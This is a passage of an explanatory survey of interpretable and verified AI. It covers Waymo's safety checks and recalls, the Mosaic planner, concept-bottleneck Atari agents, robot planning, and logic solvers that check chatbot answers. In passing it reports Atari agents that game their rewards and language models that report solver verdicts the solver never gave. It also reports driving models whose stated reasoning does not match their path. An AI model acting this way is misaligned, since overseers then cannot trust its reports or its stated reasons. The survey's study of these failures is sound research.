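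A check also needs a rule that applies to the situation. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The car could drive past without hitting anything, so a collision test would accept the path, and the car depends on its vision-language model to suggest another route. In other cases, the car detects the hazard and still does the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off while its lights were still flashing. A checker with the right rule is well suited to catching such mistakes, since the relevant fact seems to have been available. The flood recall came five months after Waymo described its validation layer, which evidently did not prevent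 this mistake.

### Mosaic, an open system with published measurements

Waymo's two posts include no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how many crashes it prevents. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler checker of this kind, using two existing planners on nuPlan, the simulation benchmark also used to test Motional's planner.

One planner, PDM-Closed, is rule-based. It follows the center of the lane and creates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It then simulates each candidate, assuming other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the best one using a fixed scoring rule. The other planner, FlowDrive*, uses a neural network that transforms random noise into a path. The asterisk marks a version with extra processing that makes its maneuvers more varied.

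At every time step, Mosaic goes through the same procedure:

1. Each planner proposes a path.
2. A shared verifier rejects any path that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds.
3. A scoring function chooses between the paths that remain.
4. If the verifier has rejected both, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

The score multiplies several safety and progress factors, so that a zero in any of them rules a path out, and then multiplies the result by a weighted average:

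S = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14

Suppose two paths are fully comfortable and differ only in their scores for progress and time to collision. The first scores 0.9 for progress and 0.6 for time to collision, which gives an overall score of 0.76. The second scores 0.5 and 1.0, which gives 0.82, so the car takes the slower path with more room. An engineer can trace every such choice, but as with CW-Net, the readable part only chooses among candidate paths, and FlowDrive*'s network remains opaque.

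The table gives results for 1,118 scenarios in which the other vehicles react to the car. The driving score is out of 100 and also covers progress, comfort and traffic rules.

| Planner | Safety check | At-fault collisions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | its own | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* | its own | 25 | 92.96 |
| Both | none | 40 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed | shared verifier | 17 | 92.37 |
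| FlowDrive* | shared verifier | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both (full Mosaic) | shared verifier | 16 | 94.18 |

Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each original planner. The verifier accounts for this improvement, since either planner alone had about as few collisions once it had the same verifier. Combining the planners instead raised the driving score. The original planners already had a similar check, but it worked only below 5 meters per second and braked about half as hard. The experiments don't separate the effects of checking at all speeds and braking harder.

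Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions. Ten were unavoidable for any planner. In five, the simulation started with the car in a collision or just before one, and the other five involved ghost or unstable detections, which nuPlan treats as real objects. Excluding these ten, the verifier cut collisions from 30 to 6. Of those six, two were really the other vehicle's fault, and four came from noisy perception data or the assumption that everyone keeps a constant speed and direction.

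The verifier rarely had to stop the car, because when one planner proposed a dangerous path, the other usually had an acceptable one. It rejected both paths in 197 of 166,806 time steps.

These results are encouraging for checking as a method, but nuPlan can't test the missing-chain case. The benchmark only counts collisions with objects in its recordings, and the verifier uses those same objects. If a pedestrian were missing from a recording, they couldn't trigger the verifier, and hitting them wouldn't count as a collision.

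When the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded movements, Mosaic scored 95.56, also the best result in the comparison. On interPlan, a harder set of 80 unusual scenarios, it scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive*. In scenarios with crashed cars on the road, each planner scored zero on its own and Mosaic scored 29.80. In the construction-zone scenarios, of which there were only ten, it scored 17.85, no better than either planner. Mosaic chooses between two proposals, so it can't do much when neither is good.

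### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were down by 82%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent analysis of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

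This is strong evidence that the cars are safe where they mostly drive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. The cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The miles accumulated over several years and many software versions. To measure what the validation layer contributes, Waymo would have to compare the same planner with and without it, as the Mosaic experiments did, probably in simulation.

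The record is also of little use for judging freeway driving, since an earlier version of Waymo's comparison used crash rates for surface streets. Construction zones on freeways have been a recurring problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, lists six times in April when cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on June 25.

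The problem returned in the fall. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" there. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zone incidents.

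Waymo then recalled all 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo had no remedy yet except to keep the cars off freeways. The second recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. In August, the company had used police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car understand.

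Blaming these failures on the architecture would be just as hasty. A strict two-part system would also enter a closed lane if its perceiver missed the closure, and a purely end-to-end system could too. A fair comparison would require data on how often cars with different architectures enter the same closures.

The July filing attributes the May incidents to cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". As with the forklift, the fault could lie in perception or in the decision, and a checker could have blocked the action only if the fault was in the decision. Waymo's engineers should be able to tell which it was by checking whether the car's scene description at the time included the closure. The public explanation leaves both possibilities open, and the June update changed both recognition and priorities.

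## Pong and robot arms: agents that act on named objects

Researchers can hide or freeze a single object in an old video game and run the same agent again, which is hard to do on a road. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses nine Atari games to extend the concept bottleneck from labeling pictures to acting. The agents learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions, receive points as rewards and gradually favor the actions that earn more. An agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In an ordinary deep agent, the policy is one neural network that turns pixels into joystick moves.

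### Objects, relations and actions

The new agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), choose every action in three steps:

s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t

Here s_t is the latest frames of the game. Ω_t is a list of the objects in them, with each object's kind, size, color, orientation, and current and previous position. Fixed formulas use that list to compute Γ_t, a set of relations such as distances and speeds. The policy then picks the action a_t. A small neural network learns this policy, and an algorithm copies the network's behavior into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that people can follow. In one frame of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

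An object's position in a game is of little use until the player compares it with another object's position. A decision tree tests one number at a time, so it can't easily subtract one position from another. Without precomputed relations such as distance, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while neural policies, which can compute distances themselves, did clearly worse in only one. Relations add many inputs, because ten objects form 45 pairs, each with several possible relations. Delfosse and colleagues therefore let people remove relations a game doesn't need.

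The table gives the average scores. "Guided" means that people removed concepts and, in some games, added extra rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
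| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Even without guidance, the SCoBots matched or beat the deep agents in eight games and came close in Freeway. But these deep agents were fairly weak. On an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat an agent's last move, the same kind of deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The deep agents also didn't get the extra rewards that raised the guided SCoBots' scores in Kangaroo and Skiing.

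### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's tests for one frame, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent largely ignored the ball. They noticed that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%, so the paddle's height was a good guide to the ball's.

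Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 100, the opponent's at 120 and the ball at 121. The rule "move up if the opponent's paddle is higher than yours" then gives the right move. If the opponent stays at 120 while the ball drops to 60, the rule still moves the paddle up, and the agent misses.

To confirm the finding, the researchers used a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. The SCoBots and the deep agents, all trained on ordinary Pong, dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agents therefore had the same flaw. Saliency maps had not revealed it because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing sensibly.

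Deleting the opponent from the object list corrected this. An agent trained on the shorter list could play against the invisible opponent, which was almost guaranteed because its input was the same whether or not the opponent was visible. The more informative result is that it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, which shows that it could learn to play well from the ball alone.

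Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to what advocates of the two-part design hope for. Every fact on the list was true, the mistake was in the reasoning, and people found it by reading. A separate group confirmed the flaw with another method. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a small network trained on six numbers from a custom version of Pong, with a penalty that removed most of its connections. The remaining connections showed the same reliance on the opponent.

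Researchers can find a fault in an agent without knowing how to fix it. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so the agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. The guided SCoBots completed the level after the researchers added a reward for moving toward the joey. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

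### Perception supplied by the game's memory

A tool called OCAtari gave the SCoBots the positions of the paddles and the ball, which the game stores as numbers in its working memory, so they did not have to learn to recognize these objects. The experiments therefore did not test the perceiver, the part of the design where most of the earlier failures occurred. There were no learned concept scores through which extra information could leak, and the label "ball" always referred to the ball. The results show what a readable policy can do with nearly perfect facts, but not whether a neural network could supply such facts.

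Delfosse and colleagues partly addressed this by hiding objects 5% of the time and randomly shifting their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents had neural policies instead of decision trees, and random errors are easier to average out than systematic ones. If a perceiver located the ball by looking at the opponent, the Pong flaw would return because the position labeled "ball" would depend on the opponent, and deleting the opponent from the list wouldn't help.

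The list of objects can also leave out information the agent needs. In MsPacman, the player moves through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't describe where the walls are. Delfosse and colleagues leave concepts like the maze's layout to future work.

### Robustness and readability in later agents

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that named objects alone don't protect an agent from shortcuts. They trained Pong agents on different inputs and then changed the opponent. All the agents in the table had neural policies. Scores range from −21 to 21.

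| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Pixels, background blacked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| List of object values | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent that received a list of objects lost every point once the opponent stopped moving, while an agent that still worked from pixels played almost as well as before. The researchers think image networks favor relations between things that are close together, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is just as easy to use as the ball's. People can delete an entry from the list, but they first have to know which one, and they can't tell that from a neural policy. Blacking out the background isn't a general remedy either, since it made agents more fragile in a modified version of Riverraid.

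Readable trees helped across a wider range of games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered games, most of them easier than the originals. One version of Freeway, for example, stops the cars that a chicken has to avoid. SCoBots lost 20% of their performance overall, the smallest drop of any agent tested, but they still failed in many games where the rules had changed. Human players improved in 13 of 15 games.

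Another problem is that a relation's name can mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only on the same platform, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the left at any depth. In earlier systems, programmers wrote each definition. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general definition from a language model and lets training adjust it to earn more points, with a penalty for straying too far. Too strong a penalty lowers the score, but with too weak a penalty "left of" may stop meaning anything a person would recognize. The same trade-off arose in choosing the weight on the concepts in jointly trained bird and knee models. GRAIL also runs a neural policy from pixels alongside its logical rules and blends the two, which creates a side channel around the rules.

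Rules for individual joystick moves can also become too numerous to read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, therefore use rules only to choose between skills. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one rule might be "go to the surface if oxygen is low", and a neural network trained for that skill then works the controls. In one variant, the rules only narrow the options and another network makes the final choice. These agents also receive facts about objects ready-made. The rules are short enough to inspect, but the neural networks that carry out the skills are opaque, so perception is no longer the only opaque part.

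Interventions can reveal how such agents work together. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained teams of agents with concept bottlenecks and replaced what each agent reported about its teammates. The team's performance dropped if the agents had been coordinating, but not if they had been acting independently. The same method exposed "lazy" agents that left the work to others. *Prism* (2026) applied a similar test to the board game Go. Replacing the moves chosen under a single concept with random legal ones cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%, although that concept was active in only 15.4% of positions. Such tests show that a concept affects the outcome, but not that its label is accurate.

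### A robot that plans the Tower of Hanoi

In robotics, the main alternative to a readable planner is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, π0, with a neuro-symbolic system on a simulated Tower of Hanoi, in which a robot arm moves a stack of blocks from one area to another, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least fifteen.

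The neuro-symbolic system works as follows:

1. A standard planning program receives the starting arrangement and the goal and computes a sequence of moves.
2. A trained object detector and a small prediction model estimate the blocks' positions from two cameras.
3. For each move, neural networks turn those positions into movements of the arm.

The researchers trained two versions of π0. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

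| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (unseen) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |

The neuro-symbolic system used about an eightieth as much energy for training and about a tenth as much per three-block game. It was also the only system to solve the larger puzzle.

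Explicit planning doesn't account for all of this advantage. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to imprecise movements rather than a wrong order of moves. If each of seven moves succeeds 87% of the time, all seven would succeed in only 38% of games, close to the 34% observed. The version given a correct plan did even worse, so a missing plan can't explain its failures. With four blocks, it seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks despite instructions to do otherwise.

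The symbolic side also learned from more than demonstrations. The 50 training demonstrations showed only single stacking moves, while π0 had 300 longer ones. Nobody wrote out the puzzle's rules, but people labeled the transitions between arrangements, and the data included which transitions were feasible. A solver then worked out when each move is allowed and what it changes. The feasibility data was a substantial hint, because the puzzle consists mostly of rules about allowed moves. At test time, the user specified the starting arrangement and the goal, so the planner did not have to rely on learned perception for these facts, and the cameras mainly guided the arm.

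The study is good evidence that explicit rules reduce the data and energy needed for a task that has a few clear rules. It doesn't show how well the planner would work with facts from its own cameras, or how newer models would perform. Language models can also supply plans. GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave an optimal plan in 84% of trials and an invalid one in the rest.

### Tasks without a ready-made description

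"The red block is on the blue block" is easy to state and check, but specifying when a towel counts as folded or how to grip a soft bag is much harder. End-to-end models avoid this problem because they need only images and an instruction, and they have improved quickly. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise one such model's average success from 31.9% to 90.0% on six simulated tasks from RoboTwin, a robot manipulation benchmark. On LIBERO, another benchmark, it reached 99.0% on average and 97.6% on the part with longer tasks. π0's failure on the Tower of Hanoi therefore doesn't mean that such models can't complete tasks with many steps.

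They still have trouble with precision. *Harness²* (2026) tested eight fine-grained tasks, including plugging in a charger and inserting a key. π0.5, the successor to π0, averaged 0.8% even after training on demonstrations of each task. A system in which a vision-language model built additional control structure around learned components averaged 69.0%. So structure helps outside puzzles too, but people can't necessarily audit a program that makes a robot more capable.

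Mixed designs are common as a result. *SkipVLA* (2026) replaces some of a model's steps with classical planning, cutting energy use per trial on a real arm by 52.4% for one model and 29.1% for another. Learned planning is also spreading to tasks that suit classical planners. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a real arm that attempts a four-disk Tower of Hanoi using a learned model of how its actions change the scene, with a symbolic planner used only to generate the practice moves.

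### Whether written reasoning governs the movement

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move, which might seem to make a separate reasoner unnecessary. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined this in models that plan a car's path. Such a model first produces a text z from its observation o and then an action a:

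π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

The first factor on the right contains o as well as z, so the action can bypass the text, just as a language model's answer can bypass its chain of thought.

The text had three parts: a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" or "keep lane". The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check five links, including whether the description matched the image and whether the path matched the justification. In a pilot with 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

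On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, a model trained only to imitate examples passed all five checks 27.7% of the time. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. A model trained with an additional reward from Pinocchio, a smaller network that detects inconsistencies, reached 61.4%. Its path error was about 4% larger than that of the model trained only for accurate paths.

They also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The four models produced both a fitting reason and a path that matched it in only 4.5% to 7.6% of scenes. One model's output included a reason to slow down for a cyclist and a planned path that sped up. The generated images were unlike anything in training, so the low figures don't measure ordinary driving. The Pinocchio model's lead is also fragile, since it succeeded in five scenes and the lowest-scoring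 model succeeded in three.

Even perfect consistency would not prove that the text controls the path, since a model that bypasses its text can still write a matching justification. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and define a stricter standard, under which changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text must make the planned path turn right. They consider this impractical as a training goal and use consistency instead. The Tower of Hanoi experiment accidentally included something like the stricter test when researchers gave π0 the correct instructions and the arm carried out a different sequence.

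### Memory, hidden objects and lasting errors

Completeness is a stricter condition for an agent's concept list than for a picture's:

a*_t ⊥ (x_1, …, x_t) | c_t

Here a*_t is the right action at time t, c_t is the current list, and x_1 to x_t are all the observations so far. Once the list is known, the observations must add no information about the right action. A single frame of Pong fails this test because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. SCoBots solve the problem by also listing each object's previous position. For a robot clearing a workspace, the list may need to include what the robot did ten minutes ago.

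A designer can keep this memory readable by updating a list of facts after every step:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, ĉ_t, a_{t−1}), a_t = f(b_t)

The memory b_t combines the previous memory, the newly reported concepts and the last action. If people can read the update rule u as well as f, they can trace an action back to the observation that led to it. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph of permitted steps with a memory that stores the current step, completed actions and visual evidence. The visual evidence is harder to audit than a list of steps.

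A robot also can't see inside a closed cupboard, so "no cup" may only mean that it hasn't looked there. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) first makes targeted observations to collect the few facts a task requires, then passes them to a symbolic planner. It completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated household environment and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. This approach works best when the facts stay true until the plan is finished. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the robot will be following a logically correct plan based on an outdated fact.

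An agent's mistake can persist in its memory and change the situations it meets later, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect how it classifies the next. If a robot wrongly records a drawer as empty, all its later plans may leave the drawer out, so it never looks inside and corrects the record.

One response is to store how certain each fact is and where it came from. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a proposal from Bosch without experiments, illustrates this with a robot that fastens screws. A vision model identifies a screw's thread as M3 with 70% confidence, while the design file gives the hole's thread and material with certainty. The planner looks up a torque limit of 0.6 newton-meters for that hole and can refrain from acting if a fact it needs is too uncertain.

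Confidence values don't help with a concept that nobody listed, such as a metal chip in the hole. For these cases, the Bosch design relies on force measurements. If the torque rises unexpectedly, the robot backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again, and if that fails, it calls for help. The robot can thus react to a problem it has no name for, as long as the problem causes an effect it can name, such as rising torque, before the damage is done.

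## Policy questions: a language model that translates and a logic engine that decides

A refund policy, a tax form and an airline's baggage terms already consist of rules, so nobody has to train a reasoner for them. The hard part is extracting the facts that the rules mention from a customer's email. A language model can do this by translating the email into logical statements, and it often translates the written policy as well. The language model is the system's perception component, with text as its input instead of pixels. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then derives the answer and can list the rules it used.

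People used to write all the logic by hand, as Sergot and colleagues did in 1986 when they turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced Logic-LM, which had a language model write the formulas and revise them after errors. In *LINC*, also from 2023, a language model translates premises and conclusions into first-order logic, a notation that can express "all" and "some", and a theorem prover does the deduction.

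### From a refund policy to a proof

Take a store with this policy: "Customers can return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery if it is unopened." The language model defines three variables. The number d is the days since delivery, U stands for "the item is unopened", and R stands for "the customer gets a refund". It then writes the rule:

R ↔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ U)

The double arrow means "exactly when", and ∧ means "and". A customer writes that her headphones arrived 12 days ago and are still sealed. The model translates this into d = 12 and U = true, and the answer follows in three steps:

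1. Since 12 is less than 30, she is within the time limit.
2. U is true, so both conditions hold.
3. By the rule, R is true, and she gets a refund.

A solver typically proves this by searching for a case in which the rule and the facts are true but R is false. No such case exists, so R follows. In logical notation, M ∧ P ⊨ C means that the rules M and the facts P together entail the claim C. The solver can also prove that the claim is false, or find that the rules and facts neither prove nor disprove it.

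The policy's wording leaves more open than the formula does. It promises a refund *if* the item is unopened, which translates only to (d ≤ 30 ∧ U) → R. A solver can't prove from this that a customer with an opened item gets nothing. The double arrow adds "and not otherwise", which most readers would assume. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found many such gaps in real confidentiality agreements. When they relabeled a set of legal inferences by strict logic, 89 that had counted as settled became undetermined. Somebody has to decide which assumptions to add, and people don't always agree, as the study's two annotators gave the same label 81% of the time.

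### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Another customer writes that her headphones came 12 days ago, she tried them once, and she hasn't opened the box since. The language model picks up "hasn't opened the box" and outputs U = true. The solver follows the same three steps and proves that she gets a refund. The proof is valid, but the answer is wrong because U is false. The ambulance proof failed to help the person on the road in the same way, since it was correct only for the symbol "pedestrian".

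An employee who compares "unopened: true" with the email can spot the mistake, change the entry to false and run the solver again. The solver can't detect this error because it has no access to the email.

The model can also mistranslate the policy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies such errors, and each kind would change the refund rule differently.

| Error | Resulting rule | Effect |
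|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | R ↔ (d ≤ 30 ∨ U), with "or" for "and" | refunds sealed items after a year and opened ones after a week |
| Wrong negation | R ↔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ ¬U) | refunds only opened items |
| Reversed direction | R → (d ≤ 30 ∧ U) | never proves that anyone gets a refund |
| Omission | R ↔ d ≤ 30 | refunds opened items |
| Fabrication | R ↔ (d ≤ 30 ∧ U ∧ receipt) | refuses customers without a receipt |

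It makes sense to check the rules before anyone uses them, because a mistranslated rule affects every customer it applies to, while a misread email affects only one. Settling the rules in advance also limits hidden reasoning. If the model writes both the rules and the facts for each question, it can work out an answer without showing how and then write a program that produces that answer, in the extreme case just "R = true".

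The list of steps must also come from the solver. Wang and colleagues asked five language models to write formulas, run a solver on them and report its verdict. All five sometimes reported verdicts that the solver did not give. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reported verdicts were right 83.0% of the time, while the solver's verdicts on the same model's formulas were right 74.5% of the time. As with the machine-labeled concepts, someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick the less faithful version.

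### Asking the citizen to check

Showing facts to the person who supplied them can reveal whether the system misread them. In *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, Chalkidis, Cosma and colleagues (2026) built a prototype chatbot for an 11-page Danish guideline on contact with people infected with Covid-19. People modeled the rules by hand as a graph of steps and the conditions between them. A rule engine uses the graph to choose the next question and reach the conclusion, while the language model only interprets the citizen's replies.

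In their example, the chatbot asks whether the citizen lives with the infected person, and the citizen replies, "No way, it is my neighbor". The interface displays the interpretation, "No", below the reply, and the citizen can correct it. If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the chatbot asks for confirmation before it uses that answer.

The engine checks that a date field contains a date and that a choice is on the list, but it can't detect a valid value that misrepresents what the citizen meant. The language model supplies no confidence score to flag such errors. Chalkidis and colleagues call this the main remaining risk. They haven't measured how often such errors occur and plan to test the chatbot on invented cases reviewed by case workers. They also report that the graphs become hard to understand beyond 20 to 30 activities, which is a low limit for most laws.

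Citizens can easily confirm whether they live with someone. The correction is less reliable when a term has a legal meaning they don't know, or when they would benefit from an error, like the customer with the opened headphones.

### Amazon's cross-checked translations

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system from Amazon Web Services that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the procedure:

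1. A language model translates the policy into variables and rules, which people can inspect, test and correct.
2. For each question and answer, three language models separately translate the text into facts and a claim.
3. A solver compares the translations. Unless all three agree in meaning, the system reports that the text is ambiguous.
4. The solver tests the claim against the rules. If the claim is neither proved nor refuted, the system gives one scenario in which it is true and one in which it is false.

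For the customer who tried her headphones, a single translator that reported U = false would be enough to block the approval.

The solver can also find possibilities that a language model overlooks. In one example, a park sells discounted credits, but using them caps the senior discount at 25% instead of 40%. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough for a low-season visit. Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right, and two Claude models accepted it. The solver found that buying 15 credits lowers the total to $35.34.

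An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, which gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about wrong ones. Nobody had corrected the translated policies. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
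| Amazon, one translator | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Amazon, three must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 13.6% |
| *LINC* | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

The system's main advertised figure is 99.4% soundness, meaning that 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. To reach 99.4%, the system withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. An employee who sees "valid" on the screen needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was about one time in eighteen.

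By that measure, the system was only slightly more reliable than a language model that judged the answers directly, and it approved about a quarter as many correct answers. *LINC* made one wrong approval but failed to produce usable logic in 696 cases. An and colleagues, whose employer sells the service, argue that a false approval in finance or healthcare is far worse than a referral to a human. Their argument is reasonable where enough staff can handle the referrals.

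The system's other advantage is that people can repair it. In a small test with Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. One fault came from a general statement that passengers who don't board a flight that operated get no refund, although the policy later lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The system displayed the two conflicting rules, so a person could see what to fix.

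A chatbot can also use the solver's scenarios to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But each extra check is another chance to approve a wrong answer. In the main test, a wrong answer had a 1.8% chance of approval. If an answer stayed wrong through four checks with independent errors, that chance would rise to 7%.

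### Twenty facts and two translators

The refund rule needs only two facts, but a tax return or a benefits claim may need twenty. If a translator gets each fact right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty right in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). To get all twenty right in 99% of cases, it could misread only about one fact in 2,000. Some wrong facts don't change the answer, so the final answers may be right more often. But when a rule requires every condition to hold, misreading one condition as unmet is enough to refuse a valid claim.

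Cross-checking two translators catches fewer errors when the same causes mislead both. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. But if half of each translator's errors have a cause that misleads both, such as an ambiguous sentence, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases for that reason and in another 0.06% or so by coincidence. The total is about 2.6%, ten times the rate for independent errors. A third translator would remove most of the coincidences but leave the 2.5%.

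Amazon's results fit the second calculation much better. One translator approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. Three independent translators with that error rate would all approve the same wrong answer about once in 9,000 cases, but the system did so in 10 of 558 cases. One cause of these shared errors is the policy translation, since all three models used the same uncorrected rules. If a rule mistakenly allows refunds for opened items, three perfect translations of an email will lead to the same wrong approval.

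The language models also tend to make the same mistakes:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.
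- On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).
- Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had GPT-5 translate 100 tax cases and the relevant law into programs. It got 53 right and 13 wrong, and the other 34 programs failed to run properly. When they accepted only answers that two separate attempts agreed on, 31 were right and 5 were wrong. With independent errors, fewer than 2 would have been wrong.

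Repeated translations can agree on an error. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, sampled 30 translations of one programming task. Eight contained the same mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. They built two artificial formal languages with such different structures that the model can't express its first idea the same way in both. Their system accepts a translation only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. On both benchmarks they tried, this raised the share of accepted translations that were correct.

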